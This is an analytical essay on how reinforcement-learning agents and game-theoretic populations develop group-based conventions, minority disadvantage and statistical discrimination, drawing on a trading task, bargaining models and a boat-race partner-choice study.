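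At first, the label is only a rough guide to what a member sells. If the choppers and miners in the wood group all sell what they are good at and come to market equally often, a decider that always guesses wood is right two times in three. It earns an average of 1/3 of a point per sale, compared with 1 point if it knew every seller. Once half the miners have switched to wood, it is right five times in six and earns 2/3 of a point. Once all the miners have switched, guessing wood is always right, so the decider would gain nothing by telling the sellers apart.

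The decider can know every seller, as the argument by Gelpí and colleagues requires, but the result still depends on how slowly the decider learns. If it knew each seller after a single meeting, it would not need the label.

People also generalise from individuals to communities when they learn conventions. *From partners to populations* (Robert Hawkins and others, 2023), which Gelpí and colleagues cite, explains this with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The model's learner keeps one estimate for each partner and another for the partner's community. The learner relies on the community estimate for strangers and gives more weight to a partner's own record as that record grows.

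For example, suppose the learner's estimate for the wood group counts as much as three past sales, two of wood and one of stone. If one member then sells stone n times in a row, the learner's probability that this member will bring stone next time is

(1 + n) / (3 + n).

The learner's estimate of the probability that a member will sell stone starts at 1/3, then rises to 1/2 after one stone sale and 2/3 after three. But the learner also estimates how alike the members of a group are. If nearly everyone in the group has sold wood, the group estimate might carry the same weight as 30 past sales, 29 of them wood. A member would then have to sell stone 28 times in a row to bring the probability up to 1/2. Minority agents who conform therefore make the group estimate both more extreme and harder to override.

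The market decider's network has no separate levels for groups and individuals, but it also learns about the group first. In both cases, a miner's own record can correct the stereotype only if the miner keeps selling stone.

### When conforming pays

A simplified calculation shows when a miner in the wood group should give up selling stone. Let s be its chance of success each time it tries to collect a resource, and q the chance that the decider guesses that resource. Collecting two units takes 2/s steps on average. The miner then needs 1/q attempts to sell them, because it keeps its goods after a wrong guess and can try again. One sale therefore takes about

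2/s + 1/q

steps. For stone, s is 0.75. For wood, s is 0.25, and the chance of a matching guess is 1 − q if q now stands for the chance that the decider guesses stone.

| Chance that the decider guesses stone | Steps per sale of stone | Steps per sale of wood |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 33% | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| 15% | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 22.7 | 9.1 |

The two are equal when q is about 0.15. Above that, the miner should keep selling stone even though many of its sales fail. Below it, the miner earns more by selling wood, which it collects a third as fast as stone.

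An accurate expectation about the group is not enough to make the miner conform. Choppers outnumber miners two to one, so a decider that matched its guesses to the group's makeup would guess stone a third of the time, and the miner would still do better with stone. But reward favors guessing wood more often than that. If two-thirds of the offers are wood, guessing wood two-thirds of the time earns an average of 1/9 of a point per sale, while always guessing wood earns 1/3.

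Miners who keep selling stone instead of conforming push the decider toward guessing stone. They keep returning with the same unsold stone, so the decider meets them disproportionately often. When it guesses stone 15% of the time, a miner selling stone spends about 71% of its steps trying to sell, while a chopper selling wood spends about 31%. With 25 miners and 50 choppers, that makes about 18 offers of stone per step and 15 of wood. A decider that looked only at the label would therefore guess stone more often, settling at about 21% of the time, and miners would still do better selling stone at that rate.

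Only a few miners need to switch to wood before the rest benefit from switching too. If 4 of the 25 switch and the decider guesses stone 15% of the time, there are about 15.0 offers of stone per step and 15.8 of wood. The decider then has reason to guess wood even more often, and selling wood becomes the better choice for the remaining miners. Early in training, when agents act almost at random, a few miners could easily switch by chance. If choppers outnumber miners three to one, a decider that looks only at the label passes the threshold without any miner switching. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that smaller minorities conform more.

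The calculation leaves out builders, attempts to sell without enough goods, and the lower value that agents place on later rewards. Including a discount factor of 0.9 lowers the threshold only slightly, to about 14%. The gap in skill matters more, because an agent with more to lose from changing its work should hold out longer. Tang and colleagues gave specialists a success rate of 0.95 at their own work and 0.15 at the other kind of collecting, which puts the threshold at about 8%.

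The same agents can therefore settle into either of two stable patterns. If the decider knows the sellers individually, each sells what they are good at, and nobody gains by changing. If it expects wood from everyone in the wood group, they all bring wood, and nobody gains by changing alone. Selling according to one's label is thus a convention. Which pattern forms depends on whether the decider learns to tell the miners apart before too many of them have given up selling stone.

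### Whether building would pay better

The calculation so far compares selling one resource with selling the other, but the agents can also build houses. A chopper or a miner has only a 5% chance of building one successfully, but a house is worth 15 times as much as a sale. Whether building is worthwhile depends on what happens to the wood and stone when an attempt fails.

Collecting one unit of each material takes a chopper or miner about 5.3 steps. If a failed attempt leaves the materials intact, the agent needs about 20 attempts to succeed, so it earns 15 points in 25.3 steps.

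| Activity | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Building, if failure leaves the materials intact | 0.59 |
| Selling the skilled resource to a decider that expects it 95% of the time | 0.27 |
| Building, if failure uses up the materials | 0.12 |
| Selling the unskilled resource to a decider that expects it 95% of the time | 0.11 |

Tang and colleagues write that building consumes wood and stone "if successful", which suggests that failed attempts don't use them up. Gelpí and colleagues say only that building consumes the materials. If failed attempts don't use them up, building is by far the best choice for everyone, and an agent in the earlier version of the task should spend nearly three-quarters of its turns on it. But minority agents in that version tried to build in only 1.7% of their actions. Either failed attempts did use up the materials, or the agents missed their most rewarding option.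 They could well have missed it, because 19 out of 20 attempts bring no reward.

Tang and colleagues cite the 1.7% to show that minority agents did not collect their unskilled resource mainly to build houses, since they tried to sell it more often, in 4.4% of their actions. That argument holds whether or not failure uses up the materials. The claim that agents conform to maximise their rewards is less secure, because even if the materials are used up, building gives a conforming agent slightly more reward than selling does. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a seller facing a strong enough expectation does better by conforming than by continuing to offer what it is good at.

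### Employers whose beliefs come true

Economists had already shown how a belief about a group can make itself true. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury described a job market in which workers decide whether to pay for training. Employers cannot see who is trained. They see only a worker's group and an imperfect test result, and they set a stricter standard for a group in which they expect few trained workers. A worker's reason to train is the better chance of promotion:

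gain from training = pay rise × (chance of promotion if trained − chance if untrained).

Suppose the pay rise is worth 10. If employers promote 80% of a group's trained workers and 30% of its untrained ones, training is worth 5. If they distrust another group and promote only 20% of its trained workers and 5% of its untrained ones, training is worth 1.5. Workers whose training costs 3 will therefore train if they are in the first group but not if they are in the second. Fewer workers in the distrusted group then train, as the employers expected, even if the two groups began with the same abilities and costs.

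The miners in the wood group face a similar choice, since an expectation determines what their effort is worth. But employers' beliefs change workers' actual qualifications in the job market, whereas skills are fixed in the produce-and-trade task. The market decider correctly expects the miners to bring wood, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are bad at mining. Employers' distrust holds back a whole group, while the trading convention disadvantages a minority within each group.

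In Coate and Loury's model, favourable and unfavourable beliefs can each sustain themselves, but the model does not explain how employers come to hold one rather than the other. In the simulation, researchers can follow that process from the start, when the decider has no expectations.

### Labels with no initial difference

In the trading task, the label is informative from the start because choppers outnumber miners in the wood group. Other models produce stereotypes without an initial difference between the groups. In *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026), simulated people belong to one of two groups and begin with no opinion about lattes. By the end, members of Group A like lattes, members of Group B dislike them, and people in both groups associate lattes with Group A.

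Nothing like this happened in the first study by Gelpí and colleagues, where codes were unrelated to skill and the sellers kept to their own specialties. The conformity threshold may explain the difference. A decider that has learned nothing guesses stone about half the time, so a miner needs only 4.7 steps to sell stone but 10 to sell wood. A small chance imbalance in the decider's guesses cannot outweigh that gap. The simulated latte drinkers have no skill or taste that favors one choice over another, so an accidental association can grow.

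The agents in *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* also learn by reinforcement, and they can use visible markers to solve a pure coordination problem, in which agreement matters but neither option is better. The markers become irrelevant when one option is better. In the trading task, wood and stone sell for the same price, so a label can settle who sells which.

The agents in the marker model also need a moderate aspiration, which is the payoff they regard as good enough. If their aspirations adjust to what they have been earning, many agents end up outside the range in which they can learn. They then behave at random, and the link between marker and behaviour breaks down. The market decider has no such fixed standard, since PPO compares each reward with the critic's current estimate.

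### Why the agents do not announce their goods

Gelpí and colleagues say that the task has the same structure as any other coordination problem, and that it represents situations in which people choose whom to deal with while knowing little about them beyond their beliefs about a social category. This is their reply to the objection that a seller could tell the buyer what it has brought.

The reply supports the relevance of the task but does not show that the result would hold if the agents could communicate. Sellers in this task have no reason to lie, because they earn nothing unless the buyer's guess matches what they offer. A buyer that understood an announcement could therefore trust it, except when the seller has too little to sell. A miner from the wood group would announce stone, sell it in about 3.7 steps, and have no reason to collect wood.

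However, an announcement means nothing to an untrained network, so the sellers and buyer would need to form another convention about what the announcements mean while the buyer was also learning from the label. If the buyer learned the label first, miners might already be bringing wood by the time it could understand an offer of stone. Neither version of the task includes messages, so the experiments do not show which the buyer would learn first.

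The objection is strongest for an ordinary market stall, where the seller can show the goods. It is weaker when people have to act on an expectation before they meet. An employer who picks interviewees from a list of names never hears from the other applicants, and a student choosing a course of study has to guess years in advance what employers will expect.

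## Who gains and who loses from a convention

A miner who switches to selling wood earns more than it would by not switching, which is why it switches, but it may still earn less than it would have without the convention. How much it loses and whether the population as a whole gains both depend on what would have happened otherwise.

### Rewards in the trading task

Tang and colleagues compared agents' earnings under a market decider that learned to predict sellers and one that guessed at random. Majority and minority agents earned about the same under the random decider. Under the learning decider, majority agents earned more, minority agents earned less, and average earnings rose. That average covers only choppers and miners in the wood and stone groups.

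Minority agents conformed most when they were a small minority in a large population, so they presumably lost the most there too. But Tang and colleagues break down only behaviour, not rewards, by population size.

The average reward was also higher in simulations where majority agents earned more, and slightly higher where minority agents earned less. The first link is unsurprising, since the majority's rewards make up most of the average. The second is more informative because lower minority rewards should, on their own, have reduced the average. But the size of the majority could explain both links, since a larger majority raises the average and also puts more pressure on the minority to conform.

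In the 2025 study, Gelpí and colleagues reduced the penalty for conforming. A miner that switched to wood collected a third as fast as before switching, compared with less than a sixth in the earlier version. They also gave each seller its own network. In the earlier version, all the miners in the wood group shared one policy, so they switched to wood together or not at all, which may partly explain why conformity varied so much between simulations.

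Gelpí and colleagues also used a different baseline. They compared rewards under the convention with rewards in their first study, where no group label was available and the decider learned about each seller individually.

| | Change in reward | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Majority agents | +1.36 | 0.49 |
| Minority agents | −3.62 | −1.31 |
| Whole population | −0.13 | −0.35 |

Majority agents probably gained because a decider that goes by the label is almost never wrong about them, whereas the decider in the first study made some mistakes about everyone. The wood and stone groups had twice as many majority agents as minority agents, but each minority agent lost 2.7 times as much as each majority agent gained. If the three groups were equal in size and the convention made no difference to builders or the house group, then a third of the population gained 1.36, a sixth lost 3.62, and the average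 fell by 0.15, which is close to the reported figure.

### Guesswork or personal knowledge

The average rose in one study and fell in the other, but the results are compatible because a convention can be better than random guessing and still worse than knowing each seller personally.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two baselines are. It uses the 2023 version's success rates (95% for skilled collecting and 15% for unskilled) and the earlier estimate that a sale takes 2/s + 1/q steps, where s is the seller's chance of collecting a unit and q is the decider's chance of guessing correctly. The table gives average sales per 100 steps for choppers and miners, leaving out building. In the middle column, all minority agents conform and the decider always guesses according to the label.

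| Majority's share | Random guessing | Full conformity | Knowing every seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.4 | 29.7 | 32.2 |
| 80% | 24.4 | 27.2 | 32.2 |
| 70% | 24.4 | 24.6 | 32.2 |
| 60% | 24.4 | 22.1 | 32.2 |

The convention raises average sales above the level of random guessing only if the majority's share is more than about 69%, and it never does as well as personal knowledge. The average also combines unequal results. Under full conformity, a majority agent makes 32.2 sales per 100 steps, while a minority agent makes 7.0.

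Which baseline is more realistic depends on how well buyers and sellers can get to know each other. The decider in the first study by Gelpí and colleagues could only guess about sellers it had never met, so random guessing is a fair baseline for a market of strangers. But it learned to predict nearly all the sellers it dealt with regularly. When the same sellers keep coming back, the convention saves time at the start, but it can cause a lasting loss because it removes the evidence the decider needs to learn what each seller is good at.

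### How a whole group can lose

In both versions of the trading task, the wood and stone groups mirror each other and the two resources sell for the same price, so neither group as a whole does worse than the other. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that their results could extend to conventions that disadvantage an entire group, but they did not simulate such a convention, which would require roles with unequal rewards.

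*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) describes a model in which pairs of agents divide a pie. Each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70%. If the two demands add up to no more than 100%, both agents get what they demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The game has three equilibria in which neither agent randomizes its demand: an equal split, and a 70–30 split in either direction.

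Each agent has a dark or light tag, which does not affect its abilities. It remembers the most recent demands made by dark and light opponents. It usually makes the demand that would have earned the most against opponents with the current opponent's tag, but occasionally it chooses one at random.

Suppose a light agent remembers ten demands by dark agents, five for 70% and five for 50%. Demanding 50% would have earned it an average of 25%, because it would have got nothing from the five opponents that demanded 70%. Demanding 30% would have earned it 30% every time, so it demands 30%. Dark agents that meet enough opponents like this one learn to demand 70%, which gives other light agents a reason to demand 30%.

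In simulations with 50 agents of each colour, some societies reached an equal split between the groups. In another society, after 225 rounds, dark agents were demanding 70% from light agents and usually getting it, although agents of the same colour still divided the pie equally. In another, dark agents also dominated light agents and divided the pie equally among themselves, but light agents could not agree on how to divide it with one another. These societies differed only in their random starting points and the chance events that followed.

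Axtell and colleagues show mathematically that if agents have long memories and rarely choose at random, a society will spend most of its time near the equal split in the very long run. But it could take an extremely long time to get there. Even with only ten agents of each colour, societies left the unequal state too rarely for the researchers to measure how long it lasts.

Conceding to the other group can still be better than having no convention. In a version without tags, some societies never settled on a way to divide the pie, and their agents averaged about a quarter of it per meeting, while a light agent that always gives way gets 30%. Ben is in the same position when he agrees to hear Bach every time.

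### The Red King effect

The two colours were equally common, so either could have gained the advantage. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2017) asked what happens when one group is smaller.

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population and people meet at random. In 100 meetings, a minority member meets about 90 majority members, while a majority member meets about 10 minority members, so minority members get nine times as much practice at dealing with the other group. If each person remembers the last ten demands from the other group, a minority member replaces all ten memories in about 11 meetings, but a majority member needs about 100.

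Faster learning can be a disadvantage. In Bruner's main example, two people divide ten units, and each can demand 4, 5 or 6. If the other side's demands are evenly spread at first, demanding 4 always earns 4. Demanding 5 succeeds two times in three and earns 3.3 on average, while demanding 6 succeeds one time in three and earns 2 on average. Minority members soon learn to demand 4 from the majority. Majority members learn more slowly, and they increasingly meet minority members who demand only 4, so they learn to demand 6. By then, a minority member who demanded 5 would usually get nothing.

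Bruner simulated this using the replicator dynamic, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than their group's average become more common. When the groups were the same size, they settled on an equal split in nearly 60% of simulations, and each group got the larger share in about half of the rest. When the minority was 1% of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62% of simulations and the larger share in less than 7%. No agent in the model is prejudiced, and both groups have the same abilities and want the resource equally.

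This is a cultural version of what biologists call the Red King effect, in which the slower-evolving of two species that benefit each other gains more. Its opposite, the Red Queen effect, favours the faster-evolving species. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, explains why slowness helps with Schelling's example of two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

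O'Connor tested the effect with agents that respond to their own memories, like those of Axtell and colleagues. It was stronger than in Bruner's model, and with some settings a large majority was almost certain to get the bigger share. This is compatible with Bruner's finding that the effect disappears under another standard model, the best response dynamic. In that model, the same fraction of each group revises its behaviour at every step, however often its members meet the other group. But O'Connor's agents learn only from their own meetings, so the minority again learns faster.

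Group size is only one reason why a group might adapt faster. O'Connor describes a proof by the economist Peyton Young that the group with the shorter memory tends to receive less, because its members react more readily to a few unusual demands. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) also found, in a model of how co-authors order their names, that senior researchers who are expected to contribute more adapt faster because they have more to lose if a collaboration fails. This can lead to conventions that favour junior authors.

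### When the minority comes out ahead

The same speed can help a minority if its best early response is to ask for more. O'Connor varied the lowest possible demand while keeping the total at ten units. The table compares the results with the average earnings from each demand when the other side's demands are evenly spread.

| Possible demands | Low | Equal | High | Group favoured by unequal sizes |
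|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | Majority |
| 3, 5 or 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Majority |
| 2, 5 or 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Minority |
| 1, 5 or 9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | Minority |

The direction changes when the high demand begins to earn more than the low one. In this calculation, that happens when the low demand falls below 2.5. The minority's advantage in the last two rows is small because an equal split is the most common result there.

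Bruner found a clearer reversal in the Battle of the Sexes, the game in which Anna and Ben choose between Bach and Stravinsky. In Bruner's version, two groups prefer different meeting places. When one group made up 5% of the population, mixed pairs settled on its preferred place in more than 64% of simulations. The payoffs in Anna and Ben's game show why. A person whose partner chooses at random gets an average of 1 from choosing their favourite concert and 0.5 from choosing the other. A small group of people like Anna would quickly learn to insist on Bach when they meet outsiders, and the majority would gradually learn to join them.

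Asking for little is a safe choice in the bargaining game, but the concert game has no safe choice, because a person who goes to the concert they like less may still find nobody there. Whether a small group loses therefore depends on the kind of problem the convention solves, even though players prefer different outcomes in both games.

Several realistic conditions favour the majority again. When O'Connor allowed any whole-number demand from 1 to 9, minorities had a slight advantage, but the advantage shifted to the majority when the agents were also averse to risk. O'Connor modelled risk aversion by valuing x units at 3 ln(x + 1), so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Against opponents equally likely to make any of these demands, this lowers the best demand from 5 to 3. O'Connor also cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more averse to risk, so a minority that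 is already poor would be more exposed to this effect.

Initial suspicion between groups can also favour the majority. O'Connor made some agents demand the high amount the first time they met someone from the other group. With a majority of 90% and possible demands of 3, 5 and 7, the chance that the majority ended up with the larger share rose from 20% to about 85% as this behaviour became more common. Minority agents learn from the early high demands to give way, while majority agents meet too few minority members to learn the same. Existing discrimination also strengthened the effect, for the same reason.

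A person's alternatives to a deal also matter. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of O'Connor's 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness* discusses unequal disagreement points, which are what each side receives when bargaining fails. Suppose the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, and one side receives 3 units even if there is no deal. If the other side makes each demand equally often, asking for 5 earns the first side an average of 4.3, compared with 4 for the safe demand of 4, so it has less reason to give way, whatever its size.

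Bruner found that the unequal convention was just as likely when people met members of their own group more often, although minority members suffered from it less often. Such separation reduces both groups' meetings with outsiders, but the ratio between their rates can stay the same. For example, a 10% minority might meet outsiders in 72% of its meetings instead of 90%, and the majority in 8% instead of 10%, which keeps the ratio at nine to one.

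When the minority made up 25% of the population, its disadvantage disappeared if people misidentified each other's group more than 5% of the time, and an equal split became overwhelmingly likely. This effect of group size therefore requires group membership to be easy to recognize. Bruner thinks race and gender often meet this condition, but does not claim that the effect explains most real cases of minority disadvantage. Group size also cannot explain inequality between men and women across a whole society, since their numbers are about equal, though it might matter in professions that women entered in small numbers.

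### A test with people

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, looked for the effect in an experiment with 112 people. In each of 14 sessions, they divided eight people into groups of six and two without telling them about the groups. Participants played only against the other group, so the two minority members played in all 100 rounds, while the others played in about 33 each. Participants had to choose 4 or 6, with no equal split available because people are strongly drawn to it. What they earned affected their payment.

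In the first 20 rounds, the groups chose 4 about equally often. In the last 20, minority members chose it 69% of the time and majority members 50% of the time (p = 0.04). The result varied widely between sessions: the minority chose 4 more often in nine of them, but in one the majority chose it more often by 41 percentage points. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive because the experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. The experiment also shows only what happens when people cannot choose an equal split, which is the most common result in many of the models when groups are the same size.

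### What deep reinforcement learning has reproduced

Deep reinforcement-learning agents have reproduced some of these inequalities. In the trading task, their conventions benefit the majority within a labelled group and disadvantage the minority. Smaller minorities conform more. Tang and colleagues cite Bruner and O'Connor as earlier evidence that group size matters.

In the trading result, small minorities lose because they contribute little to what the market decider learns about their label. This differs from the Red King effect in Bruner's model, where minorities lose because they learn too quickly. Sellers in the trading model never trade with one another, and all deal with the same decider, so a seller from a small minority does not meet the other side more often than any other seller does.

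Other learning algorithms have produced unequal bargains between equal agents. Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, studied wage bargaining in which firms and job candidates take turns making offers and can threaten to walk away. They proved that two groups of equally qualified candidates can receive different wages at equilibrium. For example, suppose firms meet both groups equally often, each further round of bargaining reduces the value of a deal by 10%, and walking away costs a tenth of its original value. One group could then receive 80% of the value its work creates while the other received 20%, and nobody could gain by being the only one to change strategy.

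Kamp and Fish also showed that two learning algorithms can reach unequal bargains in a simplified game with one firm and one candidate. Whether they do depends on the starting point and the tie-breaking rule. The algorithms use no neural networks, and a game with only two players cannot show an effect of group size.

No published experiment appears to have tested the Red King effect with deep reinforcement learning. One reason to expect it is that these agents also learn from their own encounters, and an agent in a 10% minority would meet the other group nine times as often as a majority agent would. But neural networks also generalise. Majority agents would mostly bargain with one another, and if they learned to split equally among themselves, they might do the same with the few minority agents they met. The minority would then adapt quickly to a majority that already demanded an equal share.

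## Choosing partners by colour

The sellers in the trading task cannot choose their buyer, and the buyer has to guess about every seller that comes to market. People can often avoid anyone they expect to be a bad partner. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues gave agents this choice in their simulated boat race, where an agent that avoids partners of one colour rarely finds out whether it misjudged them.

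### The value of knowing individuals

The researchers first worked out how much an agent could gain by telling its partners apart. Their model uses the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare. A hunter who hunts stag gets R if the partner does the same and S if the partner hunts hare. A hunter who hunts hare gets T if the partner hunts stag and P if the partner also hunts hare, where R > T ≥ P > S. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a hunter gains nothing by abandoning a partner who hunts stag, but hunting stag alone gives the lowest payoff.

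In the model, an agent that always hunts the stag chooses a partner in each of n rounds. Some partners always cooperate and others never do. Let ρ be the chance that a partner chosen by colour cooperates. The researchers compare four policies, from "visual unconditional", which uses only colour, to "omniscient", which requires knowing everyone's behaviour from the start. The payoffs in the table assume R = 3, S = 0 and ρ = 0.5.

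| What the agent does | Expected payoff over n rounds | 2 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by colour every time (visual unconditional) | n(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) | 3 | 12 |
| Chooses by colour, but keeps a partner that cooperates | nR − (R − S)(1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ)/ρ | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Chooses by colour once while watching everyone, then picks a known cooperator | ρR + (1 − ρ)S + (n − 1)R | 4.5 | 22.5 |
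| Picks a cooperator every time (omniscient) | nR | 6 | 24 |

An agent that keeps cooperative partners has one by round i unless its first i choices were all uncooperative, so its chance of having one is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁱ. At ρ = 0.5, this chance is 1/2 in the first round, 3/4 in the second and 7/8 in the third.

Remembering a single partner is therefore very useful if there are enough rounds to benefit from it. Over eight rounds it raises the payoff from 12 to 21, and watching everybody else adds only another 1.5. Over two rounds, remembering one partner adds just 0.75, because the agent can use what it has learned only once.

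Knowing individuals is worth less when colour is a good guide. If ρ is 0.9, an agent that goes only by colour earns 21.6 over eight rounds, and one that also keeps good partners earns 23.7, a gain of about 2 points instead of 9. An agent that learns in a strongly biased community therefore has little to gain from telling its partners apart, even though it would need that skill if it later met partners whose colour meant nothing.

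The 2026 paper *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* studies how agents learn to cooperate under a similar rule called Out-for-Tat, which keeps two players together only if both cooperated. The rule is fixed in advance, whereas agents in the boat race have to learn for themselves that a good partner is worth keeping.

### Six players and three boats

Six players, each purple or teal, cross a river eight times per episode to reach apples, which give them reward. A boat needs two rowers, who can each paddle or flail. Paddling is like hunting the stag. It works best if both rowers do it, but it is risky with a partner that doesn't. Flailing is safe but earns less than paddling together.

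Barriers block the boats before each race, giving players time to move around and approach one another. Once two players are behind a boat's barrier, nobody else can force their way in, but either player can still back out and try another boat. A player that takes a seat but fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode.

Each player also wears a badge, a 2 × 2 pattern of light and dark pixels that is unique within the episode. The badges change between episodes, so judging players as individuals is harder than in the trading task, where identity codes stay the same. A rower has to notice how another player rows, connect this with the badge, and remember it until the next race, which only an agent with memory could do.

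Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) included the race in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a collection of more than 50 simulated worlds for testing how agents interact with unfamiliar partners.

### Growing up in biased company

The researchers trained each agent in a community of 20 bots, ten purple and ten teal. Ten of the bots always paddled and the other ten always flailed. Communities differed only in how closely colour was linked to rowing. In one with a fairly strong link, for example, eight purple bots and two teal ones might paddle. In the most biased communities, all the bots of one colour paddled and all those of the other flailed. The agent met five randomly chosen bots in each episode.

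In biased communities, a partner's colour was a better guide to whether it was a paddler. Agents from these communities had not simply met worse partners, since every community had the same number of paddlers.

After training, the researchers froze the agent's network and tested it among unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed. A frozen agent with memory can still learn who paddles during an episode, because its internal state keeps changing, but it cannot revise the habits it brings to each new episode. It is like someone who grows up among unusual people and then moves to a place where the old associations don't hold.

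### The discrimination index

To measure the bias, the researchers recorded how often the agent shared a boat with each of four kinds of partner: purple cooperators, purple defectors, teal cooperators and teal defectors. Defectors are the bots that flail. If P stands for the share of races with each kind, and the letters p, t, c and d stand for purple, teal, cooperator and defector, the discrimination index is

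D = |P(p,c) − P(t,c)| + |P(p,d) − P(t,d)| − |P(p,c) − P(p,d)| − |P(t,c) − P(t,d)|.

The first two terms compare partners that row alike but differ in colour, and the last two compare partners of the same colour that row differently. A positive score therefore means the agent chooses more by colour than by behaviour, and a negative score means the opposite.

| Partners chosen | Purple cooperators | Purple defectors | Teal cooperators | Teal defectors | D |
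|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any purple player | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Any cooperator | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | −1 |
| Anyone at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Purple cooperators only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the index. An agent that rows only with purple cooperators scores zero, the same as one that chooses at random, even though it never chooses a teal player. This could easily happen if an agent always tries purple players first and stays with the first one that paddles. By the eighth race it almost certainly has a purple partner that paddles, and its score has fallen from 1 to about 0.01. It still excludes every teal player, so a falling score can mean that an agent has become choosier within its preferred colour.

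### What memory changed

The table shows the average scores of agents with and without memory when they met the unbiased bots. The published scores appear to be D multiplied by 100, and random choices can produce scores from −10 to 10.

| | First race | Eighth race |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Without memory | 8.7 | 13.2 |

An ideal agent from a biased community would choose partners by colour in the first race, when it knows nothing else about anyone, and by behaviour in the last. The agents with memory moved only a little way in that direction, and those without memory became more biased. A frozen agent without memory responds to the same image in the same way in every race, so the increase must come from changes in what it sees. For example, some players may have dropped out by then, or the remaining players may be standing in different places.

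Three of the four averages are within the range that random choices can produce, so they are weak evidence of bias by themselves. The comparison between communities is more convincing, because agents discriminated more in the test when the link between colour and rowing had been stronger during training. None of the network designs the researchers tried ignored colour after biased training.

The increase was roughly linear, which theory does not predict. An agent that knows nothing else about its partners does best by always choosing the colour that paddles more often, however small the difference, just as a market decider that knows only a seller's label does best by always guessing the more likely resource. A perfect maximiser would therefore discriminate fully as soon as it detected any link between colour and paddling, and slightly weakening that link would not change its choices.

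In a follow-up, *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) suggest that the agents may be hedging, because the five bots in an episode are a small random sample and the usual link is sometimes absent or reversed. Whatever the reason, a gradual response means that even a small improvement in the training community helps reduce bias.

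In the follow-up, agents with memory earned slightly more reward than agents without it, but they still chose mainly by colour in the last race. They rowed with their previous partner again about a third of the time, compared with a fifth if they had chosen at random from five players. The researchers think the difference arose because disqualifications left fewer players to choose from, and they found no sign that agents preferred particular individuals. If so, the agents had not even learned to keep a good partner, although doing so accounts for most of the possible gain in the model. That would make it hard to attribute the drop from 6.8 to 4.6 in the earlier study to agents getting to know one another.

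The agents could reach the partners they wanted. Those from communities with a perfect link between colour and rowing discriminated almost as much as the test allowed. But they lacked a better way to choose. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that the best policy is hard to discover, since an agent must watch several boats at once, remember the right badges and then find those players again. Choosing by colour is much easier to learn. It also sustains itself, because the agent then gets most of its experience with the favoured colour, and occasionally choosing the other colour at random usually brings less reward during training.

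People can also find it hard to ignore a description of a group. In an experiment from *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, 61 participants chose between players who shared money at different rates. They learned to prefer the players who shared more often. But their choices also followed stereotyped descriptions of two groups, even though they had seen members of both groups share equally often.

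### Partners that cannot change

In the boat race, a teal bot that paddles will go on paddling even if nobody wants to row with it. The agent learns a correlation between colour and behaviour that the researchers built into its community, and its choices cannot strengthen that correlation. The race therefore has no behavioural confirmation, unlike the trading task, where miners start to bring wood because the buyer expects it.

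Choosing partners by colour in the race isn't a convention in Lewis's sense either. It increases an agent's reward during training because of how the bots row, whether or not any other agent chooses the same way.

With fixed bots, the experimenter always knows which partners are good and can change the link between colour and behaviour without changing anything else. But the experiment probably understates the harm that discrimination can do. Suppose the teal players could learn, and the good partners kept choosing purple. A teal player that paddled would usually end up with a partner that flailed and receive S, the worst payoff in the Stag Hunt. If it flailed too, it would receive the higher payoff P. Teal players would then have a reason to become the bad partners that others took them for. Neither boat-race study tests this, but the payoffs make it likely.

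### Three ways to reduce the bias

Based on their results, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose training agents among less biased agents or having them evaluate potential partners more closely. The follow-up describes the first remedy as effective but difficult and costly, because real biases are complex and widespread. Closer evaluation takes time and resources, and the small effect of memory suggests that extra capacity alone may achieve little.

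The follow-up tests another remedy, making good behaviour easier to see. The learning agent saw a crown on any player that had paddled for at least 75% of its rowing in the latest race. In one version, the crown disappeared soon after the race, so the agent had to remember who had worn it. In another version, which had the strongest effect, the crown stayed until the next choice of partner.

On average, agents that saw the lasting crown chose partners mainly by behaviour in the last race and earned more reward. The exception was agents from communities where colour and rowing matched perfectly, so the crown gave them no information beyond colour during training. The crown also made no difference in the first race, before anyone had earned one.

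The researchers measured what they call awareness, the proportion of races in which an agent picked a cooperator. Half the bots cooperate, so random choice should give about 0.5. Agents with no crown or a brief one scored lower, probably because the cooperators had already paired up with each other. Awareness was much higher with longer-lasting crowns.

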